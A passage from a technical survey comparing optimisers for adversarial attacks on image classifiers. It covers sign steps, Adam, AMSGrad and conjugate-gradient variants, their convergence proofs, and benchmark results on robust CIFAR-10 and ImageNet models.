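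MDCS does not quite become the sign step as c shrinks, because its scale depends on the largest momentum each coordinate has had. With a very small c and a correspondingly large α, a coordinate takes a full step when its momentum reaches a new high and a shorter step when its momentum is below its previous high.

*Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) replaces the hard cap with a smooth one. Its attack, AI-FGTM, moves each coordinate by αₜ·tanh(λ·m/(√v + τ)). Because tanh is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at ±1, no coordinate moves by more than αₜ. With λ = 1 and α = 2, the moves in the example are 1.99, 0.92, 0.76 and −0.39 levels, close to those of hard clipping.

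A large λ acts like a small c, since tanh then returns ±1 for almost any input. The formula also omits bias correction. With Adam's default decay rates, every ratio would be ±3.16 at the first step, so tanh would give 0.996 of a full sign step even at λ = 1. By the tenth step, the ratio would be 6.5 for a coordinate with a steady gradient and about 0.34 for one whose gradient alternates in sign. Tanh would therefore separate those two clearly but treat all fairly consistent coordinates alike.

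None of these caps limits how many coordinates finish at the edge of the box. Dai and colleagues treat that as a separate problem, because saturated coordinates show up as visible speckle. Their method adds a penalty on the largest |δᵢ|. It accumulates each coordinate's displacement in a second array, uses a projection to keep that array within a fixed total, and subtracts α times the array at every step. This pushes coordinates with large displacements back towards the inside of the box. The largest |δᵢ| usually stays at ε anyway, and they suggest that the penalty works by reducing the number of coordinates at the edge.

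## What the convergence proofs show about sign steps and adaptive steps

MDCS-MI's rule that a coordinate's scale may fall but never rise comes from convergence theory, which studies whether an algorithm reaches the best point if it runs long enough. Most of that theory concerns minimising convex functions, which is the same as maximising concave ones. A concave loss curves downwards everywhere, so any local maximum is the global maximum. Sign steps can fail even on these easy losses, and three papers replace sign steps with adaptive attacks that have convergence theorems. The theorems identify a real weakness of the sign step but guarantee very little about a ten-step attack on a neural network.

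### A concave loss on which sign steps make no progress

Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, minimise

f(x₁, x₂) = c·|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, with 0 < c < 1.

An attacker would maximise −f, which is concave and reaches its maximum of 0 at the origin. Suppose the search starts at (1.1, 0.9). The gradient of f there is (c + 1, c − 1), and on the other side of the diagonal x₁ = x₂ it is (c − 1, c + 1). Its signs are therefore (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so a sign step raises one coordinate by exactly as much as it lowers the other. The sum x₁ + x₂ stays at 2, and f never falls below 2c, whatever step sizes the search uses.

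With c = 0.5 the two gradients are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). Their sum is (1, 1), so two raw-gradient steps, one from each side of the diagonal, move the point towards the origin. The two sign steps cancel, because taking the sign discards the difference in magnitude between 1.5 and −0.5.

Past gradients can restore that difference. Once both gradients have occurred equally often, averaging their squares gives both coordinates the same divisor, √1.25, and the moves keep their 3:1 ratio. Momentum is less reliable. If the search crosses the diagonal at every step, MI-FGSM leaves the line only if its decay factor μ exceeds (1 − c)/(1 + c). Setting μ = 1 always meets this condition, but μ = 0.9 does not when c is below 0.053.

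The example depends on the kink at the diagonal. Karimireddy and colleagues note that sign descent converges under more favorable conditions, such as a smooth function with Gaussian noise in the gradients. Many image classifiers have kinks, though, because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

Noise can also make the sign of the gradient wrong. In another of their examples, the true slope is 1/4, but each gradient estimate is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 otherwise. The estimate is right on average, but its sign is wrong three times out of four. This matters for attacks on models with random components. In this example, averaging 20 estimates before taking the sign, as AutoAttack's randomised variant does, would give the right sign 59% of the time and the wrong one 23% of the time.

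### A step size that grows as the gradient shrinks

Near a maximum the gradient shrinks, so a sign step's effective step size, α/|gᵢ|, grows when smaller moves are needed. An example is the loss −u²/2, where u is the distance from the maximum and |u| is the size of the gradient. The table starts at u = 5 with α = 2 and compares sign steps with a rule whose step size never grows.

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
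|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step: u | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sign step: step size used | | 0.4 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Non-growing: u | 5 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.08 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Non-growing: step size used | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The sign steps end in a cycle. In a real image, each gradient entry also changes because the other coordinates move, so the step size fluctuates instead of rising smoothly. *The Power of Decaying Steps* plots the step size for one randomly chosen coordinate and finds no sign of decay under I-FGSM or MI-FGSM.

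Such a cycle causes only a limited error, though. In this example, the search always ends within one base step of the maximum. For a ten-step attack with α = ε/10 and a budget of eight levels, one base step is 0.8 levels.

### How Adam fails, and AMSGrad's repair

Adam's divisor comes from an average of past squared gradients, but its step size can still grow. Reddi and colleagues showed that this can lead Adam to the wrong point, using a sequence of linear functions on the interval from −1 to 1. The slopes repeat in the order C, −1, −1, with C > 2. Their sum over each cycle is positive, so the best fixed point is −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), Adam ends at +1, the worst point in the interval.

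The next table gives the moves for C = 3, so β₂ = 0.1, once the running averages have settled. The moves are in units of α and ignore the slow decay of the base step.

| | Slope +3 | Slope −1 | Slope −1 | Net move per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam: √v | 2.86 | 1.31 | 1.04 | |
| Adam: move | −1.05 | +0.76 | +0.97 | +0.68 |
| AMSGrad: √v | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | |
| AMSGrad: move | −1.05 | +0.35 | +0.35 | −0.35 |

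The large slope increases the divisor for its own step, but its contribution to the average has mostly decayed by the time the small slopes arrive. Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad to fix this by dividing by the square root of the largest v so far. The step size then never grows, and the search moves toward −1. They proved that AMSGrad's regret, its total loss minus that of the best fixed point, grows no faster than √T over T steps on convex problems, so the average regret goes to zero.

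*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) extended the failure to every β₁ and β₂ between 0 and 1, with no slope larger than 3. In its example, at the usual settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam drifts the wrong way only if the large slope exceeds 2 by less than about 0.00005. Less balanced examples need longer cycles. Reddi and colleagues ran Adam with β₂ = 0.99 on slopes of 1010 once and −10 a hundred times, and it again ended at the worst point.

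Ten steps are too few for these effects to develop. With β₂ = 0.999, v can fall by at most 0.1% per step, so using its running maximum instead changes a coordinate's step by less than 0.5%. Bias correction has a larger effect. If a coordinate's first gradient is 10 and the next nine are 1, the corrected √v falls from 10 to 3.3 and the step size triples, unless the base step shrinks as 1/√t, which cancels the growth.

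AMSGrad's guarantee also depends on convexity. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives a simple non-convex problem with random gradients on which AMSGrad converges to a local maximum of the function it is minimising.

### Three attacks with convergence theorems

AdaMI and MDCS-MI both come with theorems, and so does AdaMSI-FGM, which Long, Tao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks*. AdaMSI-FGM divides the raw gradient by an AdaGrad-style average and adds momentum to the image's positions. Each iteration does the following:

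1. Compute the gradient g and update v ← β₂ₜ·v + (1 − β₂ₜ)·g². The experiments use β₂ₜ = 1 − 1/t, which makes v the plain average of all squared gradients so far.
2. Compute sₜ = λ^(t/2)·‖g‖₁ and the momentum weight bₜ = sₜ₋₁/(sₜ + 1), with 0 < λ < 1.
3. Move δ by αₜ·g/(√v + τₜ) plus bₜ times its previous change, then clip.

All three theorems assume that the loss is concave on the whole box and has bounded gradients. They bound how far the attack's loss falls short of the maximum after T steps.

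| Attack | What divides the step | Base step in the theorem | Momentum weight in the theorem | Order of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMI | Running average of squared momentum | α/√t | μλᵗ⁻¹ | Σᵢ‖mᵢ‖/T |
| MDCS-MI | Largest momentum so far | γ/√t | βλᵗ⁻¹ | 1/√T |
| AdaMSI-FGM | Running average of squared gradients | α/((sₜ + 1)√t) | sₜ₋₁/(sₜ + 1) | Σᵢ‖gᵢ‖/T |

Here ‖mᵢ‖ and ‖gᵢ‖ are the Euclidean norms of coordinate i's T momenta and T gradients. These norms grow at most as √T, so in the worst case all three bounds shrink as 1/√T. The bounds can be smaller when most coordinates have small gradients. Because λ is below 1, the momentum weight tends to zero in every theorem, so in the long run the guarantees describe attacks without momentum.

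### Why the step size must not grow

The argument for MDCS-MI follows the squared distance of each coordinate from its value at the maximum, x*. Call this distance aₜ for one coordinate, and let wₜ = 1/(2αₜdₜ), where dₜ is the coordinate's scale and αₜdₜ its step size. Projection never moves a point further from x*, and concavity turns the product of the gradient and the distance into a gap in loss. Adding up all T steps gives

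(1/M)·Σₜ [L(x*) − L(xₜ)] ≤ Σᵢ Σₜ wₜ(aₜ − aₜ₊₁) + smaller terms,

where M bounds the gradient's L1 norm. For one coordinate, regrouping the inner sum gives

w₁a₁ + (w₂ − w₁)a₂ + … + (w_T − w_{T−1})a_T − w_T·a_{T+1}.

If the step size never grows, w never falls and every bracket is at least zero. The proof can then replace each aₜ by its largest possible value, A. The intermediate w's cancel, so the sum is at most w_T·A. With αₜ = γ/√t this bound is of order √T, and dividing by T gives the 1/√T rate. The final formula in *The Power of Decaying Steps* leaves one of the smaller terms undivided by T, which would stop the bound from reaching zero, but the mistake is only in that line.

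If w goes up and down, the proof must add every rise to the bound but cannot subtract the falls, because the distance may be small when they happen. In the Adam example, √v climbs from 1.04 to 2.86 in every cycle, so the total bound grows at least in proportion to T and the bound on the average never goes to zero. Kingma and Ba's original proof for Adam assumed that w never falls.

For a running average of squares and a base step of α/√t, the step size cannot grow at step t if β₂ₜ ≥ 1 − 1/t. AdaMSI-FGM's theorem requires this condition. A constant β₂ meets it only for the first 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is ten steps for 0.9 and a thousand for 0.999.

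AdaMI uses a constant β and has no running maximum, so its step sizes can grow in long runs. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* proves convergence in its appendix only for a version without the second moment, and extends the result by analogy with earlier analyses of AdaGrad and RMSProp. This leaves AdaMI's convergence in long runs unproven.

### What remains of the guarantee after ten steps

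Under the theorems' own assumptions, no image in the box can fall short of the maximum loss by more than 2εM. A bound above this adds no information. Suppose MDCS-MI uses the best possible γ, and let M₂ be the proof's limit on the size of the momentum. Even with the smallest of the bound's three terms set aside and each coordinate's distance limited to 2ε, the bound drops below 2εM only when

T > 4·n·M₂³,

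where n is the number of coordinates. Without momentum M₂ is 1, and a 224×224 colour image then needs about 600,000 steps. The experiments set both decay constants to 0.999, which makes M₂ = 1,000 and the requirement about 6 × 10¹⁴ steps. The factor n comes from the worst case, in which one coordinate carries the whole gradient. If the gradient is spread evenly it cancels, leaving four steps without momentum and four billion with it.

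The experiments also replace the theorem's base step with αₜ = εγ/T, which is constant within each run, and set T = 10. The sum still telescopes, but w_T is now proportional to T, so dividing by T leaves a constant, and running more iterations doesn't tighten the bound. A constant step proportional to 1/√T would have kept the rate.

AdaMSI-FGM's experiments change more, replacing the step size α/((sₜ + 1)√t) with a constant 0.1 levels for a budget of four levels. Without momentum, ten steps on a steady gradient would cover only one level. With λ = 0.6 and a large, steady gradient norm, the momentum weight bₜ is about 1.29, so each move is 1.29 times the last plus a new base step, and a steady coordinate reaches the edge of the budget at the seventh step. When the model is very confident and the gradient norm is far below 1, the weight is close to zero and the same coordinate moves only about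 one level in ten steps.

The theorems for AdaMI and MDCS-MI apply to the average of all the images the attack visits, while both algorithms return the last one, which can be far from the average. In the earlier example, the sign-step iterates alternate between 1 and −1, so their average is exactly at the maximum although no iterate reaches it. Long and colleagues cite a result by Li, Liu and Orabona that one common form of momentum with a constant weight converges more slowly when judged by its last iterate. Returning the image with the highest loss avoids the problem, because the proof first bounds the mean loss over all iterates, and the highest loss is at least as large as the mean.

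### Is the loss concave in a small box?

Tao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they did not know whether sign attacks converge even on convex problems. The later papers on AdaMI and MDCS-MI assume that the loss is concave within the box of allowed perturbations, although a network's loss is not concave in general. They consider this assumption mild because the box is tiny and a successful attack finds a point with higher loss than the original image.

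The higher loss is weak evidence that the loss is concave, since a linear or convex loss also rises in some direction. For ReLU networks, concavity usually fails inside any region where the network is linear, because the class scores there are linear in the pixels and cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, which makes the loss convex in the image. The loss can bend downwards only at the boundaries between these regions. Along a straight path, the slope of a concave loss cannot rise, but the cross-entropy gradient can grow steeply as an attack lowers the model's confidence.

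A smaller box doesn't favour adaptive steps either, because the loss inside it is closer to linear, and the sign step is optimal for a linear loss. The better evidence that sign steps have a problem is empirical, such as the cycles that Doldo and colleagues observed at the edge of the box.

### Higher loss and successful attacks

Even a convergence proof that covered real networks would be about the loss, but an attack succeeds only if it changes the model's answer. A search on a non-concave loss can converge to a poor local maximum where the model still classifies the image correctly. Raising the loss on an image that the model already misclassifies does not make the attack more successful.

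Long and colleagues' results show only a loose connection between loss and attack success. On ResNet34, a mid-sized image classifier, I-FGSM's loss levelled off while AdaMSI-FGM's kept climbing to a higher value. But in a separate comparison, AdaMSI-FGM had a slightly lower white-box success rate than MI-FGSM on all four networks tested, none of them ResNet34 (99.3% against 100%, 99.2% against 99.8%, 96.1% against 97.9%, and 96.5% against 99.3%). AdaMSI-FGM's short moves on confidently classified images may be part of the reason.

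A transfer attack aims to raise the loss of a network other than the surrogate used to compute it. *The Power of Decaying Steps* motivates its method partly by the drop in I-FGSM's transfer success over longer runs, which it describes both as non-convergence and as overfitting to the surrogate. Better convergence could fix the first problem but worsen the second, because an attack that maximised the surrogate's loss more thoroughly could overfit more. I-FGSM also had little left to gain on the ResNet-50 surrogate, which it already fooled on 99.7% of images at ten steps. MDCS may help simply because its shrinking steps keep the perturbation closer to where it was early in the run. The AdaMI paper says that transfer depends on factors beyond optimisation, including the choice of loss function.

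## Attack strength with full access to the model

White-box attacks are hard to rank on undefended networks. In the paper that introduced AdaMI, at ε = 8/255, PGD fooled an undefended ResNet-34 on 98.7% of images, Auto-PGD on 99.6% and AdaMI on 100%. These success rates span only 1.3 percentage points, and an attack much stronger than AdaMI would also have scored 100%. The useful evidence therefore comes from adversarially trained models.

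Even with full access to the model, the room for improvement is small. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a sign-step attack called PMA and combined it with 16 other attacks on ten of the most robust CIFAR-10 models. Compared with PMA alone, adding all 16 lowered robust accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.28 percentage points on nine of the models and by 1.36 points on the tenth. On those nine models, a better optimiser can therefore gain more than a few tenths of a point over PMA only by fooling the model on images where all 17 attacks fail.

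### Adam against sign steps on six robust models

The most direct test of a second moment comes from the same work. In their supplement, Xie and colleagues replaced the sign step with Adam in eight attacks and ran both versions for 100 steps on three CIFAR-10 models (ε = 8/255) and three ImageNet models (ε = 4/255). Six of the attacks are PGD with different losses:

- cross-entropy;
- DLR, the loss that Croce and Hein designed for Auto-PGD;
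- the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score;
- the probability margin, which is the same difference between probabilities;
- MIFPE, a loss that limits the effect of rounding errors;
- a mixed loss that alternates between objectives during the run.

The other two, Margin Decomposition (MD) and PMA, first maximise one half of a margin loss and then the whole of it.

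The table gives robust accuracy under each attack, averaged over the six models. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The last column gives the Auto-PGD results that Xie and colleagues report for five of the losses on the same models.

| Loss or attack | Adam | Sign steps | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 64.77 | 63.37 | 63.15 |
| DLR | 63.48 | 62.32 | 62.24 |
| Margin | 62.91 | 62.00 | 61.96 |
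| Probability margin | 62.32 | 61.21 | 61.15 |
| MIFPE | 62.40 | 60.74 | 60.76 |
| Alternating losses | 61.63 | 60.66 | |
| MD | 64.41 | 60.72 | |
| PMA | 64.56 | 60.52 | |

The supplement lists each result as a pair of numbers, with Adam first. The second number matches the main paper's sign-step result in 46 of 48 cases, which confirms the order. The other two differ by 0.60 and 0.16 points, too little to change which optimiser is ahead, and the table uses the main paper's values for them.

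Adam left higher robust accuracy than sign steps in all 48 comparisons. The gap ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points with the six PGD losses, and from 2.1 to 6.6 with MD and PMA. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy under PMA was 67.72% with sign steps and 71.90% with Adam. Adam was also weaker than Auto-PGD, by 0.7 to 2.6 points, in all 30 comparisons that share a model and a loss. Xie and colleagues concluded only that Adam "does not significantly enhance" the attack, which understates these results.

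### An Adam attack that moves slowly

The result is clear for the attack that Xie and colleagues ran, but that attack differs from the usual L-infinity Adam attack in a way that probably hurt it. Adam did not update the perturbation directly. The attack sets

δ = ε·tanh(w)

and, as far as the description shows, lets Adam update w. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no coordinate can exceed the budget, and the attack needs no clipping except to keep pixel values valid. AI-FGTM also uses tanh, but to cap the length of a single step.

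The learning rate was 0.05, so w changes by at most 0.05 per step for a coordinate with a steady pixel gradient. Progress is slower than that because the gradient with respect to w is the pixel gradient times ε(1 − tanh²(w)), which shrinks as w moves away from 0 and pushes Adam's ratio r below 1. Starting from the clean image, such a coordinate can reach at most 5% of its budget after one step, 46% after ten, 76% after 20 and 96% after 40. If it then needs to move to the other side, reaching 96% of the budget there takes at least 80 more steps, and the whole run has only 100.

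PMA with sign steps can cross the whole box in its first step, because its step length starts at 2ε. The length follows a cosine curve down to zero over the first 25 steps, then repeats the curve over the remaining 75. Auto-PGD also starts at 2ε. The supplement gives an initial learning rate for Adam but no schedule. If the Adam versions of MD and PMA did not restart with a long step when the loss changed, they could not have quickly revised the first stage's result in the second. This may be why those two attacks lost about four points with Adam while the others lost about one, though Xie and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

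They also tried only one setting for Adam, a learning rate of 0.05 with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, although they tuned the length of PMA's first stage and its number of restarts on the same six models. The PMA choices changed the results little, but Adam's learning rate could matter a great deal because it sets how far the attack can move in 100 steps.

### Earlier evidence in Adam's favour

Some older work reached the opposite conclusion. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, wrote that Adam gave the most consistent results of the optimisers they tried and was the least sensitive to step size, and noted that Uesato and others had come to similar conclusions in 2018. Their usual starting point was Adam with the margin loss and a step of 0.1, which they cut tenfold halfway through the run and tenfold again at three quarters.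 They found the common recipe of sign steps, cross-entropy and a constant step of about ε/10 suboptimal on every model and dataset they had tested over the previous year.

They reported that sign steps were sometimes more efficient than Adam, for example on models whose internal units saturate, such as sigmoids. Saturated units pass on very small gradients, which may fall below Adam's stabiliser τ and shorten its steps, while a sign step keeps its full length.

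The two Adam attacks have very different step lengths. With a budget of eight levels, the first step of Xie and colleagues' attack is at most 0.4 levels. Gowal and colleagues' attack starts with a step size of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or 25.5 levels, which is about 64 times longer. Its first step sends every coordinate with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the box, as Auto-PGD's does. During the first half of the run, any coordinate with |r| above 0.63 can cross the whole box in one step, because 0.63 × 25.5 is 16 levels. For those coordinates, the projection removes the differences in length that the second moment creates, and the attack behaves like a momentum sign attack with long steps. The differences matter mainly for coordinates with inconsistent gradients, and for the rest of the image only after the step size has shrunk to 2.6 levels and then to 0.26.

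The results of Gowal and colleagues do not isolate the optimiser's effect. One comparison uses a CIFAR-10 model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The model's public leaderboard listed 56.53% robust accuracy after 1,000 sign-gradient steps. Gowal and colleagues tuned the optimiser, loss and step size together and reached 54.05% with 20 restarts of 50 steps, the same number of gradient computations. The 2.5-point drop could come from any of those choices or from the restarts.

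Part of the 2.5-point difference almost certainly came from the loss. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, attacked what appears to be the same TRADES model at the same budget, using sign steps throughout. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy from 55.47% to 54.21%, about half of that difference. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the same kind of tuning by Gowal and colleagues gave a robust accuracy of 45.18%, barely below the 45.21% on that model's leaderboard.

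Gradient masking may explain some of the rest. Gradients are masked when they give an attacker little useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby, as in the overconfident classifier that Croce and Hein described. Gowal and colleagues found that a step-size schedule could reduce the damage from masking without adding many steps. Sign steps can use a schedule too, so this advantage isn't specific to adaptive per-coordinate step sizes. Separately, a second moment could help where gradients change erratically from step to step, which is more likely on a masked model than on the smooth, adversarially trained models that Xie and colleagues tested.

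### Nearly linear models and the choice of corner

On a linear loss, the best perturbation lies at a corner of the box, and sign steps lead straight to it. Gowal and colleagues checked how close robust models come to this case. Around each test image, they computed the gradients of all the class scores at 100 random points in the box, stacked them in a matrix and computed its singular values. If a few singular values dominate, the gradients cover few independent directions and the model is close to linear. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models were almost linear within the budget, but Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model was not.

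This limits how much per-coordinate step lengths can help on CIFAR-10. Adam's steps match sign steps where the gradient is steady and are shorter mainly where it keeps reversing, which may leave those coordinates in the middle of their range. By the corner argument, this makes the attack's final loss lower than it could be, but only slightly per coordinate, because a gradient that reverses within a nearly linear region is usually small. Near-linearity thus explains why Adam should gain little on these models, but it does not easily explain a deficit of one to four points. The slow tanh steps seem the likelier cause of that deficit.

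An attack that climbs the loss perfectly can still fail on a linear model, because each wrong class has its own best corner of the L-infinity ball. The margin loss is the largest of the score differences, one for each wrong class. For a linear model each difference is linear, so the margin loss is convex and can have a separate local maximum for each wrong class. Sign steps, Adam and momentum would all climb to the nearest maximum, where the model may still classify the input correctly.

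Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional input and three classes. Only moving left fools the model, but an attack that starts to the right of the original input ends at the right edge. PGD with two random starts finds the left edge 75% of the time, while an attack that uses one start for each wrong class always finds it. They repeated the test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. PGD with two starts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs where the model could be fooled, and on 92.39% when only one wrong class was reachable. Their class-by-class attack, MultiTargeted, succeeded on all of them.

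The pattern also held on real models. With the same number of gradient computations, tuned PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.51% and that of the TRADES model to 53.70%, while MultiTargeted reduced them to 44.05% and 53.07%. On the less linear MNIST model, PGD was slightly stronger (88.21% accuracy against 88.43%) because it used all 1,800 restarts on a single loss and so explored more starting points. Gowal and colleagues tuned PGD by grid search but ran MultiTargeted with one fixed setting, Adam with an initial step of 0.1 and two tenfold reductions. The grid search for PGD also covered that schedule, so the difference on CIFAR-10 probably comes mainly from how the attacks choose which wrong class to target.

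### Conjugate gradients against Auto-PGD

Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) differs from Auto-PGD mainly in the direction whose sign it takes. Yamamura and colleagues ran both attacks on 64 robust models with the margin loss, 100 iterations and five restarts. ACG had the higher success rate on 63 models, but its median lead was only about 0.45 percentage points. Its lead was at most 1.18 points on 62 of those 63 models, and it trailed by 0.21 points on the one where it lost.

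On the remaining model, a CIFAR-10 network that Ding and others trained in 2020, Auto-PGD fooled the network on 49.67% of images and ACG on 55.77%. To find out which part of the search made the difference, Yamamura and colleagues switched between conjugate and ordinary gradients when the step size fell from 2ε to ε. Starting with conjugate gradients gave 55.77%, the same as ACG, while starting with ordinary gradients gave only 50.85%. Using conjugate gradients in the opening phase, when each step is long enough to carry a coordinate from one edge of its allowed range to the other, was therefore enough to produce ACG's full advantage on this model.

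In that phase the attack is choosing among corners, and choosing a corner often amounts to choosing a wrong class. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, ACG changed the wrong class it was aiming at on 42.47% of images, and Auto-PGD did so on 1.36%. On 96.14% of the images where ACG succeeded and Auto-PGD failed, the two attacks ended up aiming at different classes.

ACG also benefits from allowing β, the weight on the old direction, to be negative. The classical method often replaces negative values with zero. When Yamamura and colleagues did this, ACG fell slightly behind Auto-PGD on two of three models and kept only a one-point lead on Ding's. Running averages with a fixed positive decay factor, as in MI-FGSM or Adam, cannot reproduce this part of ACG because they never give the old direction a negative weight.

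ACG's usual lead may not hold on newer models. Xie and colleagues ran it for 100 steps on several of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. Six of these networks kept 0.04 to 0.11 percentage points more robust accuracy under ACG than under Auto-PGD with the margin loss, whose results appear in the main paper. They do not say which loss ACG used, and the differences are only 4 to 11 images out of 10,000, so the result is best read as a tie.

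### Losses matter more than optimisers

Antoniou and colleagues measured how the loss affects an attack that starts from the clean image and takes 100 sign steps of constant length ε/4, with no momentum or restarts. On 15 robust CIFAR-10 models, using cross-entropy for the first third of the run, then margin, then DLR lowered robust accuracy by an average of 2.7 points compared with using cross-entropy throughout. Auto-PGD improved on the constant-step attack by only 0.23 points when both used cross-entropy.

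On all 15 models, the three-loss attack also left less robust accuracy than the best of AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks in their untargeted versions (Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR, and FAB), by 0.42 points on average. Replacing its constant step size with a cosine schedule like PMA's lowered robust accuracy by another 0.15 points on average.

The best single loss depends on the model. On one CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy left 66.67% accuracy and the margin loss left 60.40%, while on another, cross-entropy was slightly better (52.24% against 52.59%). Starting with cross-entropy and switching to the margin loss gave a stronger attack than the reverse order on all 15 models. Alternating between the margin loss and DLR gained almost nothing, presumably because the two are similar.

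PMA turns out to follow the same recipe. In its first stage, a single run of PMA maximises −p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The gradient of −p is

∇(−p) = p·∇(−log p),

which is the cross-entropy gradient times a positive number. Taking the sign removes that number, so apart from rounding, PMA's first 25 steps are ordinary cross-entropy PGD. The remaining 75 use the probability margin. This may help to explain why PMA does so well. On one of the WideResNet-28-10 models in Xie and colleagues' tests, it left 67.72% robust accuracy and AutoAttack 67.75%, although PMA took about 3% of AutoAttack's time.

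The equivalence holds only for attacks that take the sign of the gradient. Adam's averages, m and v, keep the factor p, which falls as the attack succeeds, so a gradient from late in the first stage contributes less to them than it would under cross-entropy.

The table puts these effects side by side. A negative number means that the change made the attack stronger.

| Change to the attack | Change in robust accuracy (points) | Measured on |
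|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy to three alternating losses, constant sign steps | −2.7 | 15 CIFAR-10 models, Antoniou and colleagues |
| Cross-entropy to probability margin, sign steps | −2.2 | 6 models, Xie and colleagues |
| Auto-PGD to ACG, margin loss, five restarts | −0.45 (median) | 64 models, Yamamura and colleagues |
| Constant sign steps to Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | −0.23 | 15 CIFAR-10 models, Antoniou and colleagues |
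| Constant to cosine-decaying sign steps, three alternating losses | −0.15 | 15 CIFAR-10 models, Antoniou and colleagues |
| Sign steps to Adam with tanh, PGD losses | +0.9 to +1.7 | 6 models, Xie and colleagues |

The gain from Auto-PGD also shrinks as the loss improves. On the six models in the Adam test, it was 0.22 points with cross-entropy, 0.08 with DLR and 0.04 with the margin loss. With MIFPE, constant-loss PGD was marginally ahead. An optimiser that looks useful with cross-entropy may therefore add nothing to an attack that already has a good loss.

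### Random step lengths as a control

If an Adam attack did beat a sign attack, it could be because Adam gives the right coordinates shorter steps, or because unequal steps of any kind lead the search to different corners of the L-infinity ball. Random step lengths can separate these explanations because they are unequal but don't depend on past gradients.

The nearest recent evidence comes from adversarial training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) trains networks on one-step attacks, which take little compute. A network trained this way may learn to resist the exact step length used in training while remaining defenceless against PGD. *SORA* estimates how curved the loss is and sets a single maximum step length α* for the whole batch of images. It then draws each coordinate's step length at random between 0 and α*.

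An ablation on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images, removed each part of the method in turn. The network trained with the full method had 45.56% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Accuracy was 45.35% without the random lengths and 17.23% without the adaptive choice of α*. Per-coordinate randomness added 0.21 percentage points, and adapting the shared step length added about 28. Higher is better here because the figures measure the robustness of the trained network. They don't directly measure the strength of an attack on a finished model. Drawing lengths at random between 0 and α* also halves the average step, so the small gain combines the effects of varied and shorter steps.

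A cleaner control would compute Adam's ratios, keep each sign in place, and shuffle the absolute values among the coordinates. The step lengths would have exactly the same distribution but would no longer match the coordinates they were computed for. If the attack stayed equally strong, its gain would come from the variety of step lengths or from the overall step length, and random numbers could replace the second moment.

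### What a fair comparison needs

Most differences between optimisers on robust models are smaller than one percentage point, so small experimental faults can reverse them. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) examined how often such faults occur by testing 102 implementations of 20 attacks in 815 experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It scored each attack across all perturbation budgets instead of one.

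The benchmark's score is based on the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget. A stronger attack lowers the curve faster, so the area under it is smaller. The benchmark also builds an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found. The score is the area the tested attack removes divided by the area the ideal attack removes. Suppose the model has 90% clean accuracy and the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero at a budget of ten levels, so the starting area is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the ideal attack leaves an area of 3 and the tested attack leaves 3.6, the score is (9 − 3.6)/(9 − 3) = 90%.

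Attacks with the same number of iterations can have unequal budgets, because some need two backward passes per iteration and others restart or search for their own hyperparameters. Cinà and colleagues wrapped each model in a counter and stopped every attack after a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes, about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. Adam's extra arrays use memory but no extra passes, so a 100-step Adam attack and a 100-step PGD attack are equal by this measure. An attack with five restarts has a larger budget than one with a single restart. In Yamamura and colleagues' results, the four extra restarts typically raised Auto-PGD's success rate by about 0.2 points, as much as Auto-PGD itself gains over constant-step PGD.

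Two implementations of the same attack can differ in measured strength more than two different attacks do. On ImageNet with L-infinity perturbations, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in the original code. One difference was the default loss, which was DLR in the library and cross-entropy in the original. In a different library, Auto-PGD scored 26% on an L1 benchmark, against 90.9% for the original, because its default five restarts used up the allowed passes before the search had covered small perturbation budgets. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which crashed the attack. A researcher who compared a new Adam attack with a weaker implementation of Auto-PGD could report a large improvement that came entirely from a default setting.

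Among the best-scoring attacks, only a few used Adam or momentum, while nearly all normalised the gradient and all the top-ranked ones changed the step size during the run. This comparison covers published attacks and does not test Adam with everything else held fixed. It also does not show how well each attack could do with tuning, because the benchmark ran every implementation with its default hyperparameters. Defaults favour attacks such as Auto-PGD, which is designed to need little tuning, over attacks that use Adam, whose learning rate depends on the budget and on whether the attack updates δ or w.

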